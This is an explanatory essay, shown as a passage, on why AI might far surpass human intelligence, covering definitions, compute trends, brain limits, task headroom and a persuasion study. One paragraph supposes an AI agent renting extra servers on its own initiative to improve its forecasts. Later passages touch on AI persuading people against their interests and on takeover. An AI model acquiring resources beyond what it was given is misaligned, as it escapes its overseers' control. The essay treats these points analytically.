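# Why AI could become far more intelligent than humans, and why human level is an unlikely stopping point

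## Human level, the human range and superintelligence

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do the work people do by thinking, such as proving theorems, writing programs or diagnosing illness. One of its oldest aims is a machine about as capable as a person at all such work. Once machines reach that level, they might stay close to the ability of the people who build them and whose writing they learn from, or they might become much more capable.

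The British mathematician I. J. Good raised the second possibility in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and he argued that such a machine would go on to design better ones. Experts still disagree about how near it is. In September 2026, Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at MIT, said in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* that people are very close to being outsmarted. In the same article, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said that today's systems are "nowhere near" the general capabilities of humans. Much of this disagreement is about facts, but some of it is probably about which abilities the machine must be better at and which people it must surpass.

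### Intelligence, human level and beyond

Intelligence here means success at a wide range of cognitive tasks, the kind a person does by processing information rather than by physical strength. This definition concerns only results, so a machine could meet it without being conscious or working anything like a brain.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, take their bearings from a formal version of the same idea, the Legg–Hutter score. It is an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, with more weight on the simpler ones:

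$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in task $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the task. A task that needs ten more bits counts about a thousand times less. Nobody can calculate the score for a real system, so its value is conceptual: intelligence in this sense comes in degrees, and the formula has no special mark at human level. (An average can also hide a very uneven set of abilities, and some critics deny that intelligence is one scale at all.)

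The human range on a task is the span of performance from a weak adult performer to the best human alive. In chess, this range is easy to see from players' Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead means scoring about ten times as many game points as the opponent. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* puts beginners at around 800 and world champions at around 2,800.

Human-level AI, which many writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that does about as well as people across nearly all cognitive tasks. The term doesn't specify a cost, and AI Impacts (2014) distinguishes AI that matches people at any cost from AI that matches them at the cost of hiring a person. *Superhuman isn't well specified* describes how OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on a set of visual logic puzzles called ARC-AGI, at roughly $3,000 per puzzle. The average crowd worker scores about 64%, and a person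 costs about $5 per puzzle. So o3 beat the typical person at about 600 times the price, which matters more to an employer than to someone asking what machines can do. Such gaps tend to shrink. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed test score has fallen between fivefold and thirteenfold a year since 2023.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) also defined it by comparison with the best human brains rather than typical ones. A chess program is not superintelligent, however well it plays, because it can only play chess.

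In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described three forms that such a mind could take. One of them, speed superintelligence, does what a person does, but much faster. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes Bostrom's example of a whole brain emulation, a working simulation of a human brain on a computer. Running at 10,000 times the speed of the original brain, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. In one day it would have about 27 years of thinking time.

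A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. Bostrom's definition, as given in the EA Forum's glossary, also requires the group to vastly outperform every current cognitive system across many very general domains. Existing companies and scientific fields are the closest examples, but they do not meet this condition. Ten million copies of a good engineer might qualify if someone could organise them well enough to design a new power grid in a week.

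Adding people to a task is not equivalent to speeding up one person. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of finding one fact on the internet. A person who worked ten times faster would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a bit sooner than one.

The remaining form, quality superintelligence, can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all. Bostrom compares this to the difference between humans and other animals. A chimpanzee with unlimited time would still not prove a theorem. Narrow programs already do such work in a small way. In *Human ≠ AGI*, Yampolskiy (2020) gives the example of software that predicts a person's age, sex and smoking status from a photograph of the retina, which he thinks no human could efficiently learn to do.

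An AI could therefore be a superintelligence even if each copy were no better than a competent professional, provided the copies ran fast enough or there were enough of them. Bostrom also thought that any one form of superintelligence could eventually build the others.

### Better than whom

The best chess programs are superhuman whether they are compared with average players or with the best one. *Superhuman isn't well specified* gives ratings of about 1,500 for the average serious player, 2,837 for the best human and 3,700 for the best programs. In radiology, the answer depends more on the comparison group. The same essay discusses CheXNet, a 2017 program that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays and did better than three of the four radiologists in its study. Because fewer than 1% of people are radiologists, CheXNet was above the 99th percentile of the general public, but among specialists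 it was good but not the best.

Researchers compare AI with different groups of people. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose testing a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school on ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, and reporting what share of the sample the AI outperforms on each. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", which *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) sets out in a table, compare systems with skilled adults instead. The 50th percentile counts as competent, the 90th as expert and the 99th as "virtuoso", while a superhuman system outperforms everyone. The 99th percentile of skilled adults is a much higher standard than the 99th percentile of secondary-school graduates, which any working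 radiologist meets at reading X-rays. Burnell and colleagues warn that no practical sample captures the full scope of human ability, so even a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would need further scrutiny.

The hardest standard to meet is humanity as a whole, with its institutions and tools. Companies routinely design and manufacture airliners, which no individual could do alone. A petition from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms "all humans" on essentially all cognitive tasks, which could mean each human separately or everyone combined. Tegmark told CBS News that an AI smarter than all eight billion people together would certainly count. Genewein and colleagues set the bar between these two readings, defining superintelligence as AI that reliably outperforms tens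 of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years, and finishes at least ten times sooner.

They also restrict those experts to the technology of 2010. People become more capable as their tools improve, so a standard of "humans with tools" would otherwise keep rising. Without a fixed date, people could match any superintelligence by building one and asking it for the answer.

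The definition of superintelligence above compares AI with the best individual humans, which is a lower bar than the one Genewein and colleagues use. An AI could meet it and still fall short of what the world's physicists achieve together. Readers therefore need to know which comparison a writer has in mind when they say AI "will pass human level", because passing typical adults is a much more modest prediction than passing humanity as a whole.

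*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects human performance as the natural reference point for progress and proposes measuring how quickly a system learns new and important skills instead. That may well be the better target for researchers, but we still need to define human ability to ask whether AI would stop near it.

### Training, inference and compute

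Most modern AI systems are neural networks. A neural network uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. In training, a computer runs the network on enormous numbers of examples and adjusts the parameters slightly each time to improve later outputs. Inference means running the model after training. Training and inference both use compute, which is computing power counted in arithmetic operations. A developer pays for training up front and for inference every time someone uses the model. Extra inference compute can let a model reason longer about a single problem or let more copies of it run at once.

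Genewein and colleagues estimate that hardware improvements give about 1.5 times more compute per dollar each year and that spending on hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the past decade. Software progress, in the form of better algorithms, also cuts the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance to about a third each year. The three factors multiply to about 11, which Genewein and colleagues round down to a tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute", though each factor is quite uncertain.

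### Two yardsticks

Compute is an input. To measure what comes out, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems that they can score. A single benchmark has a short useful life: early models score close to zero, later ones close to 100%, and neither end of the scale separates good from better. Epoch AI, a research organisation, deals with this through a capabilities index, one number per model that combines many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the underlying method. It assigns an ability to every model and a difficulty to every benchmark and finds the values that best fit all the known results together. The standard curve for this sort of model, which comes from the theory of school testing, is

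$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

where $C$ is the model's ability, $D$ the benchmark's difficulty and $a$ the steepness of the curve. When ability equals difficulty, the model scores 50%. With $a = 1$, a model two units above the benchmark scores 88%, and one five units above it scores 99.3%, at which point the benchmark has almost nothing left to measure. Two models that never took the same test can still share a scale, provided that other models took both tests.

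According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, Epoch AI sets the index at 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5. Its benchmarks cover coding, mathematics, agentic work (multi-step tasks that the model carries out with tools), knowledge and writing. The units are arbitrary, like degrees Celsius, so 150 does not mean 15% more capable than 130. Both anchors are AI models, so they don't by themselves show where a typical adult or a top expert would fall. The method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* yields a straight-line rise in ability over time, even though the fit doesn't use dates. This regularity is striking, but a different choice of curve in the method would bend the line, so it can't show that intelligence itself rises by equal amounts each year.

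The index also leaves out abilities that have no good benchmark. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the benchmarks for attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own thinking).

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes the other yardstick, the time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the human times. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate, often 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon at 50% succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, and its horizon at 80% is shorter. The model may need only minutes for each task, so the horizon does not measure how long it can work.

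This measure adds the human comparison that the index lacks, but only for tasks with a clear end that testers can score. It mostly excludes work that depends on colleagues, taste or shifting instructions. It also can't include problems that no human has ever solved, because they have no human working time, so it would miss the performance that would show a quality superintelligence at work.

### Four separate claims

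People who argue about whether AI will far surpass humans often slide from one claim to another. Muehlhauser (2012) already kept the arrival of human-level AI apart from the further step to vastly superhuman AI. A finer division gives four claims:

1. Minds far more capable than ours are possible.
2. Human ability is a small target, and progress is likely to carry AI past it.
3. AI that does AI research would speed up that passage.
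4. An AI would itself seek more computing power.

There is one logical tie among them: AI cannot go far past people unless minds far beyond people are possible. Otherwise they come apart.

Even if minds far better than ours are possible, people might never build one, for instance because governments ban training runs above a certain size. Similarly, Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound for 27 years, but today's airlines fly slower than sound because that is more profitable.

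AI can also surpass people without automated research. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, played at a rating of about 2,850, roughly level with the best humans. Human researchers have since improved chess programs by about 850 points.

Or automated research might speed up progress towards a ceiling without raising it. Suppose AI methods can't get beyond the level of the best human experts, and human researchers alone would need ten years to reach that level. AI that doubles the pace of research would reach it in five years, but progress would still stop there.

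Whether a system seeks compute depends on its goals as well as its ability. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins better than any person but doesn't try to acquire computers. A far more general system could likewise answer what people ask and pursue nothing further. A program well below human level, however, might readily seek compute. For example, a mediocre forecasting agent with a budget and the goal of reducing its errors may rent extra servers because longer calculations improved its earlier forecasts.

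## What limits the human brain but not a machine

The argument that minds far more capable than ours are possible usually starts with two premises about how human intelligence evolved. One is that ours was the first brain able to build a civilisation, and there is no reason to expect the first to be the best. The other is that evolution worked under limits engineers don't face, such as the width of the birth canal and the energy in food. If both are true, human ability is probably well short of the maximum. How far short depends on how tight those limits are.

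### The first brain that was good enough

Bostrom, in *Science AMA series*, an online question-and-answer session, called humans the "stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". Evolution takes hundreds of thousands of years to change a brain much, but people went from the first farms to spacecraft in about 12,000. A species that had just become clever enough to pass on and build up knowledge would therefore fill the world with cities while its brain was still almost the same. AISafety.info, a site that introduces newcomers to the risks of AI, makes the same point by calling humans the first generally intelligent system that worked. The first version that works can be far from the best possible, as with the Wright brothers' first aeroplane, which stayed up for less than a minute.

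The timing is looser than this suggests, since people had brains about the size of ours for several hundred thousand years before anyone farmed. Evolution has also had longer to refine some abilities than others. Animals have depended on sight for hundreds of millions of years, and Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency*, an essay on the physics of the brain, that our visual system recognises objects in close to the smallest possible number of steps. But our ancestors didn't need to prove theorems to survive, and Cannell grants that the brain is probably very inefficient at tasks like multiplying large numbers. The premise is therefore strongest for abstract work such as mathematics and engineering.

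### Speed, size and memory

Neurons communicate in brief electrical pulses called spikes. Cannell puts a neuron's maximum rate at around 1,000 spikes a second. *Functional Characterization of Human Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived Models of the Brain* reports that recordings from the human cortex typically show far fewer, between 0.1 and 1.4 a second. Transistors in a computer chip can switch billions of times a second.

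Signals also travel slowly in nerves. *Plenty of Room Above Us* gives a top speed of 75 metres a second and Cannell gives 100, while signals in a computer's wiring move at about half the speed of light. At 100 metres a second, a nerve signal crosses ten centimetres of brain in the time an electrical signal could travel about 150 kilometres.

A neuron needs about a hundredth of a second to collect incoming spikes and respond, so the brain can complete only about 100 steps in sequence each second. It compensates by doing an enormous number of things at once, which works well for recognising a face but badly for long division, where every step needs the result of the one before. Machines can do many things at once and also complete billions of sequential steps each second.

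*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, estimates that physics would allow a machine to think 10,000 times faster than a human. It compares a transistor that switches a billion times a second with a neuron that fires 100 times a second, and assumes that imitating one firing takes 1,000 switches in a row. The estimate leaves out the machine's heat and the time it would spend fetching data from memory.

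Today's language models are far less than 10,000 times faster than people. They produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and to generate each token, a chip must read all of the model's parameters from memory. According to *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025), a review of brains and AI hardware, Nvidia's H100 chip from 2022 can read up to 3.3 trillion bytes a second. A model with 10 billion parameters of one byte each could therefore generate at most 330 tokens a second in a single stream. People speak at between 100 and 300 words a minute. At two tokens a word, the fastest speakers reach 10 tokens a second, so the model's limit is 33 times as fast. Newer chips read memory faster, and developers can split a larger model across many chips that read in parallel.

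Brain size is another limit. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and brain tissue uses a lot of energy. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think?* (2025) reports that the brain is about 2% of an adult's weight but uses 20% of the body's energy, and nearer 50% in infants. Even so, an adult brain runs on only about 20 watts. *How does connectivity between cortical areas depend on brain size?* concludes from how brains are wired that they probably give up some computing power to save energy and space. A computer, by contrast, can fill a warehouse and draw as much electricity as a town.

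A bigger brain would not necessarily be better. Cannell notes that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, the outer layer that does much of our reasoning, compared with about 20 billion in a person. So size helps only if the brain's design can use it. According to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, physics would still constrain our minds even if evolution or surgeons found a way around the limit the birth canal sets on head size, because signals take longer to cross a larger brain. This delay is much less of a problem for a machine, because its signals are over a million times faster.

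Psychologists usually estimate that people can hold only about four to seven separate items in mind at once. The closest counterpart in a language model is its context window, the text it can take into account when it generates the next token. Some current models accept a million tokens, the length of several long novels. They can still miss details in a text that long, so the comparison somewhat overstates their advantage.

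The brain compares best with machines in long-term memory. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that its synapses, the junctions between neurons, store between 59 and 590 terabytes. The largest of the 170 AI chips in the survey he uses has 0.288 terabytes. Matching one brain would take between about 200 and 2,000 such chips, well within what a single data centre holds.

Lifespan also limits the human brain. A research scientist spends about 25 years growing up and studying, works for perhaps 40, and dies without passing on most of what they know. An AI model's trained parameters are stored in a file and don't age.

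### What copying is worth

A surgeon can't copy their skill into a student. The student has to spend years learning it, and may never become as good. A developer can train an AI model once and then copy the file. Olin-Ammentorp calculates that 25 years of human life uses about as much energy as training a model with 10 billion parameters. But the next person needs another 25 years, while another copy of the model is ready within minutes.

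AISafety.info notes that the computing power used to create a model can then run huge numbers of copies of it. We can estimate how many. Take a dense model, meaning one that uses all its $N$ parameters for every token, and train it on $D$ tokens. Running the model on one token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or $2N$ operations. In training, the computer must also work out how to adjust every parameter, which takes about $4N$ more. So training takes about $6ND$ operations in total, and the same amount of compute could generate

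$$\frac{6ND}{2N} = 3D \text{ tokens}.$$

The number of parameters cancels out. A larger model costs more to run, but it also cost more to train in the same proportion.

Suppose $D$ is 15 trillion tokens, about the amount that Meta reported for its Llama 3 models in 2024. The training compute could then generate 45 trillion tokens. A person who thinks at 10 tokens a second for 2,000 working hours a year produces 72 million tokens a year, so 45 trillion tokens is about 625,000 years of work. If the training run lasted three months, the same machines could do the thinking of 2.5 million full-time workers over the next three months.

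This estimate leaves out the computation the model needs to read its instructions and documents, and the operations beyond $2N$ per token that a long text adds. Generation also uses a chip less efficiently than training does, because the chip spends much of its time moving parameters out of memory. According to figures cited in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, fetching two numbers from memory can take roughly 64,000 times as much energy as adding them.

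Developers get round part of this by batching, which means loading the parameters once and using them for many requests together. Olin-Ammentorp models the energy per token at batch size $b$ as

$$E(b) \approx \frac{mb + k}{b} = m + \frac{k}{b},$$

where $k$ is the cost of loading the parameters and $m$ is the extra cost of each request. With a large batch, the loading cost almost disappears, but each request waits longer for its next token. Present hardware is therefore much better suited to running many copies at moderate speed than to running one copy very fast.

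The weakest step in this estimate is treating a token from a model as equal to a token of human thought. Nobody knows how fast people think in tokens, and models sometimes write thousands of them to solve a problem that a person solves at a glance. If the model needs 100 times as many tokens as a person and the hardware runs at a tenth of its training efficiency, 625,000 working years shrink to 625, which is still about fifteen careers from the compute of a single training run. The copies also have the same blind spots, and they might not speed up research if they are all waiting for the same experiment.

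If one copy of a model learns tax law and another learns plumbing, a developer can duplicate either one, but combining what they learned into a single model takes further work.

### Is the brain already close to physical limits?

Cannell's essay raises a serious objection. If the brain already gets nearly as much computation out of each joule as physics allows, then hardware that matches it will have little room left to improve, and AI will have little chance to far surpass humans that way.

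The relevant law is Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information:

$$E_{\min} = k_B T \ln 2$$

Here $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature the minimum is about $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. Cannell argues that no practical computer can run at this level, because its switches would make errors about half the time, and a reliable switch needs around 50 times as much energy. He also counts a minimum energy for every nanometre a bit travels along a wire, and estimates that a synapse needs about 100,000 charge carriers to do the equivalent of an 8-bit multiplication. On these assumptions, the brain is within roughly a factor of ten of the limit for its size.

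On this account, running slowly also saves energy. An artificial brain with the same efficiency would use 10 watts at the brain's top speed, 10 kilowatts at 1,000 times that speed and 10 megawatts at a million times that speed. Something the size of a head could not get rid of that much heat.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes every step of the energy argument. A computer can in principle recover most of the energy it uses to represent a bit reliably, so reliability need not take 50 times more energy. A computer also doesn't have to multiply with a noisy synapse, and the physical minimum energy for a digital 8-bit multiplication is about 20,000 times lower than Cannell's figure. Moving a bit has no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any. In the discussion that followed, Cannell agreed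 that he should speak of limits for "conventional computation", which excludes reversible computers. These would avoid most erasure, but nobody has yet made them practical.

His figure for wires was also challenged. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reports on a contest that invited technical arguments about his claims. One entrant calculated that a 100-metre coaxial cable would lose about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, far below Cannell's theoretical minimum of about 10. Wires on real chips do lose 10 or more, but the entrant attributed this to engineering constraints. The organiser, who had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view, became much more sceptical of it.

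Estimates in scientific papers differ even more widely. Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, found that a neuron's computation uses about 100 million times the minimum energy that physics allows. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) puts the whole brain's computing and communication at just 1.26 times the minimum. The second figure assumes that the brain performs $6.24 \times 10^{18}$ operations a second, with 128 bits each.

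Other estimates are far lower. Joseph Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thought it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ operations a second are enough to match the brain. One of his methods gave a range of $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$. If we put $10^{15}$ into the 2025 paper's formula and change nothing else, the brain comes out at about 8,000 times the minimum instead of 1.26. So we can't tell how efficient the brain is until we know how much it computes.

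*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) estimates that the brain performs about 30 to 3,000 times as many operations per joule as current AI hardware. But the brain may no longer be ahead in energy used per word. Olin-Ammentorp divides the brain's 20 watts by the speed of normal speech and gets about 6 joules a word, and the language models he examined used less. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives a range for models that works out at 0.7 to 14 joules a word. Speech is a crude measure of what a brain does, since the same 20 watts also support balance and vision.

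Even if Cannell were right about efficiency, a machine could use far more power than the brain's 20 watts. A 100-megawatt data centre uses as much power as five million brains. If its chips are 3,000 times less efficient than a brain, it still does as much computing as about 1,700 brains, and if they are 30 times less efficient, about 170,000. Cannell accepts this and expects the world to be able to power billions of brain-sized AI agents with conventional hardware. He told his critics that he does not think humans are near the cap on intelligence. He was arguing against the idea that an AI could become vastly more capable overnight on the computers it already has.

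His argument does affect what kind of superintelligence to expect. A large model needs many chips just to hold its parameters, and those chips can then run many copies of the model with few extra resources. More power may therefore increase the number of minds before it produces a much faster one.

### Learning from less

People learn from far less text than language models do. Someone who hears or reads 200 words a minute for three hours a day takes in about 260 million words by the age of 20. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens takes in about 7.5 trillion words, nearly 30,000 times as many. People can also use what they have just learned straight away, as Olin-Ammentorp points out, whereas developers usually train a model first and then run it with its parameters fixed. A new employee may know after a week which of the firm's suppliers always deliver late, but a model with fixed parameters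 can use that information only if someone puts it in the context window.

One reply is that people learn from much more than words. Cannell estimates that we take in about $10^{15}$ bits through our senses in a lifetime, most of them visual. 7.5 trillion words, at his figure of ten bits a word, contain less than a tenth of that. But this can't explain the whole difference, because people blind from birth learn to reason well without most of those bits.

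Board games give a cleaner comparison, since a person and a program can learn from the same kind of experience. Cannell claims that AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself Go by playing against itself, matched human champions after about 40,000 games, roughly as many as a professional plays in ten years. The 40,000 figure seems to be a mistake. His working gives 100,000 updates of about 4,000 positions each, or 400 million positions, which is four million games at his rate of 100 positions per game. On those numbers, AlphaZero needed about 100 times as many games as a professional plays in ten years.

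The Go program learned slowly from each game, but it still became stronger than any human player, judging by its results against other Go programs. Slow learning did not hold it back because it could easily generate more games. The same should be true wherever a machine can produce its own practice material, and the developer needs to run that practice only once to give the resulting skill to every copy. It won't be true of a surgical complication that doctors have seen only 30 times, because there a learner who gets more from each case has a real advantage.

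The human lead in data efficiency, though, suggests that machines could learn from far less data than they do now. A human brain can learn to reason from 260 million words, which proves that a physical system can do it. Engineers have not yet found the method, but nothing suggests that it works only in living tissue. A machine that learned as efficiently as a person and read as much as today's models would know much more than either.

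### Universal reasoners

The physicist David Deutsch raises a more philosophical objection in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that people are universal explainers, who can in principle understand anything that anyone could explain. If so, the gap between a superintelligence and us could never be like the gap between us and chimpanzees, because we could in principle understand any of its ideas.

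Some of this view's appeal comes from the theory of computation. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory. Yampolskiy (2017) explains in *The Singularity May Be Near* that, according to the Church–Turing thesis, a person following rules can compute exactly what such a machine can if the person also has unlimited resources. Real people have limited resources. Generating one token from a model with 100 billion parameters takes about 200 billion operations, which would take a person over 6,000 years on paper at one operation per second, without sleep.

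Computing something is also different from understanding it. A clerk who carried out those operations would produce the right token without knowing what it meant. So even if the Church–Turing thesis is true, it doesn't establish Deutsch's stronger claim about understanding.

*How Smart Are Humans?*, a post its author labels as free speculation, reaches a similar position from biology. Perhaps humans are only slightly more intelligent than other primates, say one and a half times, and owe the rest of their success to language, which lets each generation start from what the last one knew. But a species can acquire language only once, so AI may have no second jump of that size to make, and we would end up with "AI geniuses, but not AI gods".

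This is hard to test. The obvious evidence would come from people who grew up without language, but the children in the known cases also suffered severe neglect, which would have damaged their development anyway. If humans owe their success to passing on knowledge, as the post argues, then AI should benefit even more, a conclusion the post's author might not want. As one reader replied, copying a mind passes on everything it knows, while a teacher passes on only a part.

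The author grants that AI would still end up with far more "cognitive force" through speed, memory and data. He doubts that it would think much better with the same resources, since the human brain's methods might already be close to the best possible for most kinds of problem. Some problems have no known shortcut, however clever the solver. But people haven't been writing programs or proving theorems long enough for evolution to tune their brains to either, so the brain's methods for these tasks are unlikely to be the best possible.

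If human minds are universal, meaning that they can understand anything given enough time, then speed and memory become more useful. Extra time would not help a chimpanzee prove a theorem, but a mind like ours with much more time could then understand everything.

A universal reasoner can fail because the search is too long. Suppose a proof requires combining five results out of fifty, and nobody knows which five. There are about 2.1 million possible groups. A mathematician who spent one minute on each group would need nearly 18 years of full-time work to try them all. A machine of equal skill that thought 33 times faster would need about 1,070 hours, and 1,000 copies dividing the groups among them would finish in just over an hour. The mathematician could then understand every line of the proof, as Deutsch would expect.

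## Where greater intelligence stops helping

A machine that thinks 33 times faster than a mathematician finishes a long proof search far sooner, but it has no advantage over a careful player at noughts and crosses. Any careful player, even a sensible ten-year-old, can force a draw, however intelligent the opponent is.

How much a better mind would gain at a particular task depends on the task's headroom, which is the gap between the best human performance and the best possible performance. We therefore can't infer that gain from the physical limits on brains and chips.

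### From noughts and crosses to the weather

Draughts leaves only a little room to improve on the best human play. Marion Tinsley, the strongest human player on record, lost fewer than ten games in more than 40 years. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta completed a computer proof that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. A perfect program could therefore beat Tinsley only when he made a mistake, which he rarely did.

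Chess programs are already far better than the best people, and they are still improving. Most experts expect that perfect chess is a draw, though nobody has proved it, so there is probably a limit to playing strength somewhere above today's programs.

The chaotic nature of the atmosphere limits how far ahead weather can be forecast. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that weather forecasts become random about 15 days ahead. A small error in today's measurements grows until it overwhelms the forecast. If the error doubled every two days, instruments ten times as precise would extend the forecast by about six and a half days, and the true gain would be smaller because errors at small scales grow faster than that. A more intelligent forecaster with the same measurements could improve the forecast for next Tuesday, but it couldn't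 say whether it will rain on a particular day three months away.

Some problems have an answer that anyone could recognise but that takes far too long to find. An encryption key of 128 bits has about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible values. In general, trying every key of $n$ bits at $s$ guesses a second takes

$$T = \frac{2^n}{s} \text{ seconds}.$$

At a trillion guesses a second, trying every 128-bit key takes about $10^{19}$ years. A computer a million times faster would still need about 10 trillion years, roughly 800 times the age of the universe. Each extra bit doubles the work, so 20 extra bits cancel the millionfold gain in speed. Greater intelligence would help only by revealing a flaw in the cipher that made the search unnecessary, and nobody has proved that no such flaw exists.

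A good answer is often easy to find even when the perfect one is hard to find. Finding the shortest route through 1,000 towns can take an enormous search, but ordinary software quickly finds routes within a few per cent of the shortest, so a superintelligence that found the perfect route would save a delivery firm only a little fuel.

### How far ahead chess programs are

The Elo system turns a difference in ratings into an expected score, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. For a player rated $R$ against an opponent rated $R_{\text{opp}}$, it is

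$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_{\text{opp}} - R)/400}}.$$

In *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, a 2023 essay in Understanding AI, the journalist Timothy Lee gives chess ratings of 3545 for Stockfish, the top program, and 2839 for Magnus Carlsen, the top human. With a 706-point gap, Carlsen's expected score against Stockfish is $1/(1 + 10^{1.765})$, or about 1.7%. He could reach that score by drawing three or four games in every hundred and losing the rest.

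This figure is less exact than it looks, because people and programs are rated on games within their own group. The gap between the two groups depends on how the people who keep the rating lists lined up the scales. Adding 200 points to every program's rating would leave all predictions about games between programs unchanged but cut Carlsen's expected score to about 0.5%. With the 3,700 rating given earlier for the best programs, the same formula gives Carlsen about 0.7%.

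Handicap games avoid this problem because people and programs play each other directly. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* says that when programs first beat the world champion, a one-pawn handicap was enough to give humans the advantage again. Programs can now give up the equivalent of about 2.4 pawns, so top human play must be at least that far from perfect. The essay estimates that three pawns is about three times the difference between the world champion and an average grandmaster.

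After centuries of study, the best human chess players were still far from perfect play. If other kinds of thinking are similar, there is a lot of room to improve on human ability.

### Is chess a misleading example?

Lee thinks chess has misled many people. Both players can see the whole board, and simple rules fix what each move does, so a program can always play better by looking further ahead. When Lee was a student, his team beat their professor with a program that listed every possible sequence of four moves and scored the resulting positions by counting pieces.

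Lee argues that most important work is different because it depends on knowledge, which computing power can't replace. Knowing a great deal about French literature doesn't help anyone design a rocket. A physics student who reaches the frontier of the subject after 20 textbooks won't get far beyond it by reading another 180, since they mostly repeat what she knows. Much useful knowledge is also missing from public text because it is in company databases and employees' heads. Lee accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at almost all cognitive tasks, but he disputes the idea that a single system would master everything quickly enough to take over the world.

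One reader replied that chess is less special than Lee suggests. Chess has far too many possible games to search them all, so chess programs also rely on rules of thumb, such as counting a rook as five points, which people learned from experience rather than from the rules of chess. The reader also pointed to AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft better than almost all humans even though each player can see only part of the map. This weakens the argument from hidden information, but a program can produce its own practice games in StarCraft, as it can in Go, and it can't practice a real invasion that way.

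Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue more broadly in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that people's main weakness is that they are slow, and that speed matters in few real tasks. Where it does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and keep control of the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many other tasks to have a large "irreducible error", mistakes that no one could avoid because the outcome is partly random. They think trained people are already close to that limit.

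In slides for a talk, Narayanan sorts tasks by what limits human performance. In chess the limit is computation, so machines pull far ahead of people. In writing the limit is inherent in the task, and in medical research it is missing knowledge. Faster thinking helps most in chess, while in medical research someone still has to run trials to get the missing knowledge.

They also see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. People with such help can match any machine by asking it for the answer, so this claim could hold even if AI became very powerful. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* criticises the pair for treating superintelligence as somewhere between meaningless and impossible, but the pair accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely.

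Their essay is valuable here because it makes two predictions that could turn out false. It predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

### Out-arguing the debate champions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic, and the researchers measured each persuader's effect relative to that group.

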